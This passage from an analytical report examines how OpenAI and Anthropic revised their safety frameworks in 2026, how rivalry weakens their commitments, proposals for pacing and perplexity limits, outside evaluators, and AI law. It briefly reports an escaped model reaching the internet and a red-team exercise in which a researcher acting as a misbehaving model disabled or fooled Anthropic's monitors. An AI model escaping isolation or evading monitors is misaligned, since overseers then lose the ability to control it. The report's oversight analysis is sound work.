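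OpenAI announced the next revision on August 18, 2026, 11 days after it warned that Astra might be Critical. It promised to "evolve" the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite and reported that most of the existing document dated from 2023, although OpenAI had reorganized it substantially in 2025.

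OpenAI had good reasons to revise its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it. The framework covers training in detail only for models at or near the Critical threshold, so it offered little protection against such a mistake.

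By early December, OpenAI had apparently not published the new version of its framework. When it designated Astra as Critical on September 1, it linked to the April 2025 version. In November, it described its new practices, such as training without live internet access, in a blog post instead.

The choice of document matters because OpenAI promises to investigate and correct violations of its framework, but it made no such promise about the post. If OpenAI reconnected its training systems to the internet next year, it would be changing a practice, and critics would struggle to call that a breach. OpenAI also wrote in the post that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the framework makes the group responsible for assessing whether safeguards are sufficient before a High or Critical model is released.

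### Honest limits or broken promises

Companies have to be able to correct their early thresholds, some of which were too vague to apply. In version 2.2, for example, Anthropic required ASL-4 security at one threshold and expected to require it at another, but it had not fully defined ASL-4. A promise to stop until the company meets an unwritten standard could lead to an endless pause, or to a very short one if the company wrote an easy standard.

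Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, defend the February rewrite by comparing Anthropic's three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, which it believed would mean falling behind less careful rivals. It could have kept the promise and later used the footnote, but it would then have been tempted to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could have dropped the promise openly, explained why, and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they doubt that Anthropic would have paused.

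Critics can accept this prediction and still object that a commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and that withdrawing it for that reason shows it was never much of a constraint. Some people had taken the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic did not correct them. Other developers modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now feel free to weaken their own.

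Staff also have less reason to prepare for a rule that executives might relax. Suppose a security team expects a six-month pause if it misses its deadline. If the team comes to believe there is a 50 percent chance that executives will relax the requirement instead, the expected delay falls to three months, which weakens the case for hiring more engineers now.

Williams and Freund accept Anthropic's reasoning about rivals, which makes their own criticisms harder for it to dismiss. They argue that if no company can safely act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. It could also have made more promises that would be easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Fear of falling behind does not explain why it left these out.

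### Telling a correction from a retreat

Outsiders can ask when the company changed a rule, whether the change weakened its duties, what reason the company gave, whether the old rule would have applied, and who approved the change. The table lists the answers that vary most.

| Revision | Timing | Direction | Would the old rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion removed, April 2025 | No known crossing nearby | Weaker | Probably not |
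| Insiders excluded, May 2025 | 8 days before Opus 4 | Weaker | Yes |
| Pause commitment dropped, February 2026 | More than 8 months before the November designation | Weaker on pauses, stronger on reporting | Quite possibly, in November |
| Research threshold clarified, April 2026 | 7 months before the designation | Mixed | Depends on how one reads it |
| New-weapons threshold revised, May 2026 | Shortly before Mythos 5 | Mixed | Unclear |
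| Second baseline added, July 2026 | 4 months before the designation | Harder to meet | Possibly |

Timing is easy to check but can mislead when a company revises its rules often. Anthropic made two revisions in 2025, so a randomly chosen day that year had only about a 4 percent chance of falling in the eight days after one of them (16 ÷ 365). Between February 24 and July 8, 2026, it published a new version about every 34 days. The chance for a random day in that period was about 24 percent:

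(4 × 8) ÷ 134 ≈ 0.24

The eight-day gap in May 2025 was therefore probably not a coincidence. But a company about to apply a rule for the first time has an innocent reason to reread it closely, so the timing is mainly useful for choosing which revisions to examine further.

A more telling test is whether the old rule would have constrained the company. If not, as with persuasion, the company gained nothing immediate by weakening it. The insider exclusion looks worst by this test, because Anthropic was about to adopt the standard that the exclusion narrowed. The change to the pause commitment looks second worst, because the old commitment would probably have mattered in November, though Anthropic could not have known in February when it would declare the threshold met.

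A good reason for a change should explain why the company made it when it did. Anthropic's reason for version 3.1 does this, since readers had pointed out an ambiguity in a text that was a few weeks old. Its argument for excluding insiders contained nothing new, so it doesn't explain the timing. For its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic tries to avoid weakening a goal "simply because we are unable to achieve" it. This is a useful standard, but Anthropic has not applied it to the RSP. If it had, it would have found the change to its security commitments hard to defend, although its rivals' conduct was also part of its reasoning.

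At Anthropic, two executives propose every revision and the board approves it, so knowing who approved a change reveals little. It would reveal more if the trust had to consent to any change that weakened a duty. Anthropic gave the trust a similar power over the choice of outside reviewers in version 3.2, so this would not be a radical step.

A company could avoid most of the suspicion by applying the old wording to any model it was already testing when the new wording took effect. Neither framework requires this. OpenAI did this with Astra after announcing that it would replace the old wording, though the new wording does not seem to have been ready.

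## What changes when two developers cross close together

OpenAI designated Astra as Critical 25 days after warning that it might be, and Anthropic declared its own threshold met 70 days after that. When crossings come this close together, a developer has less time to build safeguards before it needs them, and a rival may use any delay to get ahead. Both pressures make a company want to hurry, but they have different remedies. Even a company with no rivals would run short of time if its models improved fast enough. It could deal with that by starting work on safeguards earlier, but it can't deal with rivalry on its own.

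### Building safeguards in time

The 25 days were enough for OpenAI partly because it was tightening protections it already had, such as isolation and monitoring. Larger changes take longer. OpenAI published its fuller set of protections for research models 11 weeks after the designation. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, cites an October statement by Amodei that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for about four months, from February to June.

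How much warning a company gets depends on how far below the threshold it starts preparing and how fast its models improve:

lead time = margin ÷ pace

Suppose a company starts work on safeguards when its models are 5 points below a threshold on some index of ability, and the safeguards take four months to build. If the index rises by 10 points a year, the company has six months and finishes two months early. If the pace doubles to 20 points a year, it has three months and finishes a month late, even though it is just as careful as before. To have six months again, it would have to start 10 points below the threshold.

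OpenAI's framework doesn't specify a margin. The company promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold, which could be six months or six weeks before it does. Even a specified margin would not be enough unless the company widened it whenever progress sped up.

When a company crosses thresholds faster, its work on safeguards also overlaps more. If each set of safeguards takes 16 weeks to build and the company crosses a new threshold every 20 weeks, its staff are building 0.8 sets at a time on average. If it crosses one every 10 weeks, they are building 1.6, and the company needs about twice as many people for the work.

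The 70-day gap between the two designations matters less here, because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for different thresholds with different staff. But they rely on some of the same outside testers. In August, METR was still finishing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident when it started its 11-week study of Anthropic. Few organizations can do this work, so two companies that cross thresholds at about the same time may have to share them when each wants more of their attention.

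### The competitor clauses

Under its competitor clause, OpenAI may lower its safeguards in an area of capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has built or released a High or Critical system in that area without comparable protection. OpenAI's safeguards then prevent less harm, since an attacker it turns away can use the rival's system. OpenAI must announce the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

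Anthropic has had no general duty to pause since February 2026, so its rivals' conduct can only add to its duties. Under Appendix A of the RSP, as worded in version 3.0, Anthropic must hold back for safety with a highly capable model if it has "clear evidence" that no rival is close behind, and must match its rivals' precautions if it has "strong evidence" that all of them are careful. If any one rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic also promises "a significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

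Crossing close together matters most for the duty to delay, which applies only to a developer with a clear lead. If Anthropic had reached its threshold a year ahead of everyone else, it would have had to delay until it could make a strong case for safety, but it has no such duty with a rival a few months behind. The duty therefore disappears when competition is closest, which is also when a company is most likely to cut corners.

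The two companies' provisions also have different effects when a company knows nothing about its rivals. OpenAI's requirements don't change, because it has to confirm that a rival is careless before it can relax them. Anthropic doesn't have to match its rivals unless it finds strong evidence that all of them are careful, so a lack of information leaves it unconstrained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. OpenAI seems to know little more. In its November 30 post, it complained of having to make important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards."

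### How two clauses can loosen each other

Suppose outsiders could score each company's safeguards from 0 to 100, and a strong argument for safety required 80. OpenAI would score 90 and Anthropic 85. As long as they were the only developers with highly capable models, Anthropic would have to raise its safeguards to 90.

Now a third developer releases a comparable model with safeguards that score 40. Anthropic's rivals are no longer all careful, so it doesn't have to match anyone. If its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approved, it could settle at 60 by arguing that its models add little to a risk others have already created. OpenAI could also weaken its safeguards to any score above 40. If it dropped to 50, Anthropic could cite a second careless rival the next time it made its case.

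OpenAI's clause rules out a change that meaningfully increases the overall risk, but a series of small changes might each look harmless and still add up. Ten changes that each raise the risk by 2 percent would together raise it by about 22 percent (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22), without either company breaching its framework at any point.

Anthropic and OpenAI can keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other only because their policies differ. If both had OpenAI's clause, each would have to stay more protective than any rival whose conduct it cited, so the less protective of the two could never cite the other to justify lowering its safeguards. Both could still lower their safeguards toward those of the third developer. Anthropic could remove part of the problem by adopting the same condition.

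There is no public sign that either company has used these provisions to lower its safeguards, and both were adding safeguards in the fall of 2026. The two companies also crossed thresholds in different areas. OpenAI can adjust its requirements only in the area where a rival has been careless, so Anthropic's faster research does not give OpenAI grounds to relax its cybersecurity safeguards.

### A game with two developers

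Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly but both end up worse off if both do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July, after the Hugging Face incident. It quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who argued that "to survive, we must coordinate" to slow down.

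Suppose two developers have each crossed a threshold. Each can hold, meaning it waits until its safeguards are ready, or proceed without them. A higher number means a better outcome for the company.

| | Developer B holds | Developer B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A holds** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Developer A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

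If B holds, A gets 3 by holding and 4 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by holding and 1 by proceeding. A is better off proceeding in both cases, and so is B. They therefore both proceed and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held.

A promise to hold doesn't change this, since each company would still gain a point by breaking it, but a penalty for proceeding does. Suppose any company that proceeds is sure to lose 2 points, for example through a fine or the loss of a large contract. Proceeding then brings 2 instead of 4 if the rival holds, and −1 instead of 1 if the rival proceeds. Holding still brings 3 if the rival holds and 0 if the rival proceeds, so it is the better choice in both cases.

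The penalty's reliability matters more than its size. In this game, any penalty above 1 point is enough to deter companies from proceeding if they are certain to receive it. But if outsiders catch only 40 percent of the companies that proceed, a 2-point penalty averages 0.8 points per company, and they still go ahead. The same penalty would work if outsiders caught more than half of them.

### What the game leaves out

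**Reputation.** A company may benefit from holding even if its rival proceeds. In his November essay, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If holding were worth an extra 1.5 points in recruits and goodwill, a company would get 4.5 by holding alongside its rival and 1.5 by holding alone. Both would beat proceeding, even without a penalty.

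thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the effect but objects that Anthropic also races to build more powerful models so that it can lead on safety, which pushes others to race too. Amodei admits this tension. He also concedes that a company can still pull others upward from second place, though less strongly, which weakens the case for needing to be first.

**Repeated play.** OpenAI and Anthropic will face similar choices with later models, so each can punish the other for proceeding. Suppose that both hold until one proceeds, and that afterwards both proceed forever. If δ is the chance that there will be another round, holding is worthwhile when:

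3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

This holds if δ is at least one third and each company can see what the other did. If a company can proceed for two rounds before its rival notices, δ must be at least 0.58. Fast progress makes the minimum δ harder to reach, because a company that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead has little reason to care about later rounds.

Customers help to set the payoffs, which the game treats as fixed. A company that keeps to its threshold loses a lot if most customers move to whichever model scores best that month. But if large buyers refuse models without adequate safeguards, a company that proceeds may lose more.

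Suppose that a third company proceeds whatever happens, and that this cuts the value of joint restraint from 3 to 0.5 for each of the other two. Those two would then prefer to proceed together and get 1 each, so they wouldn't want an agreement to hold, let alone a penalty for breaking it. More companies also weaken conditional promises. If a developer promises to hold only if all five of its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 80 percent chance of holding, the promise takes effect only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Tech Trenches makes this complaint about an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did, arguing that Anthropic would never have to keep it.

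The numbers also cover only the companies' interests, though most of the people who would suffer from a catastrophe work for neither. They are also based on the assumption that the companies want joint restraint, but Amodei still considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer. If he would not, his disagreement with people who want a pause is about more than coordination.

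### Amodei's plan for pacing

In the fall of 2026, the leaders of both companies proposed ways out of the dilemma. Amodei went first, proposing a three-step plan on September 12. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Each step is meant to make the next more credible, since nobody can rely on an agreement to slow down that they can't check.

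He proposed slowing training rather than stopping it. He argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control, but that current models provide plenty of evidence. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels.

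The plan drew an unusually friendly reaction. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. But President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI. Later that month, OpenAI told reporters that it had talked with other companies, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development, according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

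Such talks carry a legal risk. Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause even if the companies wanted one for safety. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. But according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he expected legislation to be slow, so he wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards in the meantime.

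His second essay, on November 30, relies more on the law. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days after finishing a much more capable model, a developer could not use it to make future frontier models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of the proposals and reactions to them, explains that an authorized regulator could extend the period. Another principle would tie each capability threshold to a safety standard and bar developers from training or deploying models that don't meet it.

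A waiting period would matter most if a new model could build its own successor quickly. Suppose that this took 10 days and that only the newest model was good enough to do it. Without any wait, a developer could go through about 36 generations of models in a year. Anthropic's own 14-day wait would cut that to about 15, a 60-day wait to 5, and a 90-day wait to fewer than 4:

365 ÷ (10 + 90) ≈ 3.7

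Even four generations in a year could be dangerous if each were a large advance, but people would at least have three months to study a model before it started work on the next one.

### Perplexity as a common measure

An agreement to hold at a threshold needs a threshold that means the same thing at every company, which the existing frameworks don't provide. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a threshold on November 22 in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and lower is better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a score of x means that the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens have a geometric mean of e⁻ˣ.

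| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| A future model | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

In OpenAI's experience, a rise of only seven points, from 40 to 47 percent, separated a good chatbot from a system that could settle open mathematical problems. Nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better, for instance with a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. Such a limit would also help with the shortage of time, because a company can measure perplexity early, before it knows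 which dangerous abilities to test for.

He lists several weaknesses himself. Companies use different data, the measure doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go. It also misses everything that happens after pretraining, including the reasoning techniques behind much of the recent progress. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed almost all of the progress made in that time.

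Companies' scores are difficult to compare even if they test their models on the same text, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. One company divides the passage into 250 tokens and reports 0.8 per token, while the other divides it into 200 and reports 1.0. That difference is about as large as OpenAI's whole improvement since GPT-3.5. Developers could fix this by reporting the loss per character, but differences in training data would remain. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

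OpenAI measured its own scores on its private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. Publishing them was still a concession, since they show competitors how much progress OpenAI has made. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other developers.

### Altman and Brockman's shared thresholds

Eight days later, and a few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's proposal. They want developers to agree on successive thresholds, measured by perplexity and other tests, and to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Their argument is about rivalry as much as danger, and it draws on how the September pause set OpenAI back against its competitors.

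Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's essay names no verifier, no penalty for ignoring a threshold and no specific role for governments, and leaves the first limit unspecified. In the game above, OpenAI's plan would help both companies agree on what counts as holding, but each would still gain by proceeding. Amodei's plan includes the missing penalty, since a public agency or licensed third party could block a model. He also welcomed OpenAI's measure, so the two plans could be combined, with perplexity as one of the tests and a regulator to enforce the limit.

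thezvi doubts that the legal requirements would have enough force. He can't see how to specify a risk report that Meta or xAI, or for that matter Anthropic, would find hard to game if it wanted to. This is a weaker objection to the waiting period than to the reports, since a date is easier to check than an argument. But an inspector would still have to tell research on capabilities from research on safety, which the waiting period exempts.

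### The objection from self-interest

Both companies had something to gain from these proposals, and Anthropic was about to sell shares. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press, in the story carried by ABC News, that the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms, such as the use of AI in war.

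A uniform speed limit could also favor whoever is ahead. If two companies are three months apart and both have to wait 75 days, they are still three months apart afterwards. InfoQ reproduces a more specific accusation from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, that template legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, about 1 percent of what today's leading models use. Startups that adapt an open model of that size could then face audits and other fixed costs that only large companies can easily afford.

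If Sacks has described the draft correctly, it has a serious flaw that contradicts Amodei's claim that the rules would fall on frontier companies. But lawmakers could fix this by raising the threshold, as California and New York did when they chose 10²⁶, so the flaw is not an argument against a waiting period for the largest developers. A rule also isn't bad just because a company has an interest in it. If OpenAI and Anthropic are in a prisoner's dilemma, each has selfish as well as good reasons to want a penalty that applies to both.

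Tech Trenches has a stronger case when it complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the company's six-week delay. Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one, and it decides when its safeguards are ready. Its prospectus had already disclosed in October that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches takes this as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products before and after its warnings. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 three weeks before the second.

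### Google and developers outside an agreement

Google is the most obvious threat to an understanding between OpenAI and Anthropic. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's second essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, the last of which Google ranks first on an index of coding agents. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who spoke in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement." Some commenters on the proposals told the two companies they hoped Google would crush them.

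A company can release several models from one generation, so Google's four releases in five weeks don't show that its research is moving faster than its rivals'. Google itself had found no significant acceleration in October. But customers respond to releases, and by late November Anthropic had paused general releases of its newest frontier models until it could detect misuse better. A company that pauses while Google keeps releasing models loses business whether or not Google has crossed any threshold. In September Hassabis expressed support for pacing, which would mean more if Google accepted a limit that delayed one of its own models.

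Chinese developers are further behind but harder to include. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This lead limits how much time a slowdown can buy. Suppose that the lead is nine months and that American developers work at half speed while Chinese developers carry on as before. The gap closes by half a month every month and is gone after 18 months, by which time the Americans are nine months behind where they would have been:

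18 × (1 − 0.5) = 9

If American developers slowed to a quarter of the normal speed, their lead would last only 12 months, but the delay would again be nine months. However they spread out the slowdown, they can't gain more time than their lead without being overtaken. The "year or two" Amodei hopes for is therefore mostly out of reach unless China also slows down or the lead grows. This helps explain why he pairs his proposals with tighter chip controls and stronger protection against model theft, both meant to widen the lead.

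An agreement would also have to reach developers of open-weight models before they published, because anyone can download the weights and a waiting period can't bind users who already have them. Pachocki's proposal would need the consent of at least Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. An agreement among the three leading American companies would last only until a developer outside it caught up, but it would still be worth having because those three are likely to cross the next thresholds first.

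## What outsiders can check and what the law can compel

A penalty for proceeding without safeguards works only if somebody outside the company is likely to notice. In the fall of 2026, evaluators invited by the companies saw more than any other outsiders, but they had no power to stop anything. Regulators, who had some power, saw much less.

### Outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's RSP requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are that heavy, but Anthropic alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Williams and Freund call these conditions narrow and object that Anthropic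 is otherwise "grading its own homework."

As thezvi notes, the trust had not used its power to request a review of the August report. He thinks it should request one next time. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, he adds that, as he reads Anthropic's prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, including how such tests can give misleading results. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither they nor their superiors may be related to, romantically involved with or living with anyone who works there.

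These rules exclude obvious conflicts, but the choice still matters when every candidate is honest. Suppose that five qualified groups each have an even chance of objecting to a borderline report, and that the company can guess which ones would. The chance that at least one would not object is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

The company could therefore almost always find a friendly reviewer without bribing or misleading anyone. The trust can guard against this by asking which other groups the company considered.

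Once a review starts, Anthropic can withhold from reviewers only what the law forbids it to share or what it must keep back to protect its legal rights. Reviewers also assess the public redactions, including whether the hidden material affects any of their disagreements with the company.

Since July, however, Anthropic has been able to divide a report among several reviewers. This makes sense because few groups know both virology and computer security, but it may mean that no outsider reviews the whole argument. If the chapter on sabotage depends on good monitoring, and the chapter on monitoring depends on the model being unlikely to sabotage it, two reviewers could each approve a chapter without noticing that the argument is circular.

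The reviewers' comments can also arrive as late as 37 days after the chief executive has approved the report, because reviewers receive it within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the release in only 27 days. Anthropic says it may later require reviewers to finish before the board does.

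A negative review does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. METR (2026) found the February report's argument inadequate and expected the company to change the public text. Such a change is useful to readers, but the models stayed in use.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September promise to give outsiders employee-like access goes further, because it doesn't depend on a report. Anthropic wants these "embedded evaluators" to verify that it keeps its safety commitments and to find its blind spots, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. An evaluator with that job could have tested the contractor platforms' biological filters, which were off for 11 months before anyone noticed.

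By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

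The exclusion of architecture could matter. METR had concluded earlier in 2026 that monitoring models' written reasoning was likely to work, and its *Progress Report* (2026) lists information about architecture as part of the evidence. The leading models at that time could not reason at length without writing the steps down. If a new design changed that, an evaluator without access to it would have to infer the change from the model's behavior or rely on the company to mention it.

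Inside access let METR learn things about Anthropic's monitoring that no reader of a system card could have learned independently. A METR researcher spent several weeks at the company acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. METR thought current models would find this much harder, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

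That work was part of a wider exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November, by contrast, Anthropic removed much of the key evidence from METR's study of its research speed.

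The difference probably comes from the subject matter, since evidence of a failed monitor embarrasses a company but doesn't help its rivals develop AI faster. Outside checks are therefore likely to be weakest at the automated-research threshold, even when the company and the evaluator both act in good faith.

METR has better terms than most evaluators. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report, is at that level for now. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

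Money is another source of pressure. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation work led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly at first but wants pooled or government funding in the long term.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes evaluators independent. They argued that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. A fixed fee could satisfy the last condition, but an evaluator that hopes for further work still has a reason to keep its client happy.

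METR takes no money from AI companies, but David Sacks and other critics still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Pooled funding would let an evaluator displease one company without losing its income, though it would not remove personal ties.

### Government testers and the White House

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have no product to sell, and they can work with classified information that private evaluators cannot see. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

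But both institutes have depended on developers' cooperation. The American one signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The British one had no power to make OpenAI wait until the institute finished testing Astra.

The US government became more directly involved in 2026, with a June executive order on testing frontier models, a suspension of access to Claude Fable 5 and a limited first release of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework gives the government a role in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so these interventions don't enforce the companies' promises. An executive order mainly directs federal agencies and cannot by itself create new fines for private companies, which would take an act of Congress.

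The White House returned to voluntary measures on September 29, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company is to have technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both the team and the outside auditor or evaluator. This would at least let directors hear an outsider's criticism without the chief executive filtering it.

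However, the accord is not a law, and it names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could hire auditors with very different standards and both comply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

### What the statutes require

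California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act are the main laws that affect safety frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
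| What must the developer publish? | Its framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | Summaries of its framework and model reports where needed to manage the risk; regulators get fuller versions |
| Must it follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories of the Code commit to doing so |
| Who enforces? | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |
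| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53 requires developers to have a framework if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must describe their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they will respond. The law doesn't limit how high the thresholds can be or specify which safeguards they must trigger, so California enforces whatever each developer chose to promise.

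The fines are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every 16 minutes. A company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules would probably lose far more money from customers leaving than from the fine.

The EU can do more. The Commission could fine a developer with €20 billion in turnover as much as €600 million. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict a model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. But a signatory that departs from its own framework does not automatically break the Act. The Commission would have to show that the developer had failed in its legal duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk.

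SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that reached the internet through a gap in its isolation, as OpenAI's did in September, might meet neither condition.

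Developers must send the same office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are the closest thing in American law to a check on models before release, but the public cannot read them.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess or manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an OpenAI employee who took the same concern to METR could not count on this part of the law for protection.

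Congress could replace the state laws before courts have tested them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. He found the draft stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, and did not think it clearly better than passing no bill.

### How voluntary thresholds become legal documents

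OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to serve as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. It also kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that OpenAI says go beyond current legal requirements, so it now has two sets of thresholds with similar wording but different consequences.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
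|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
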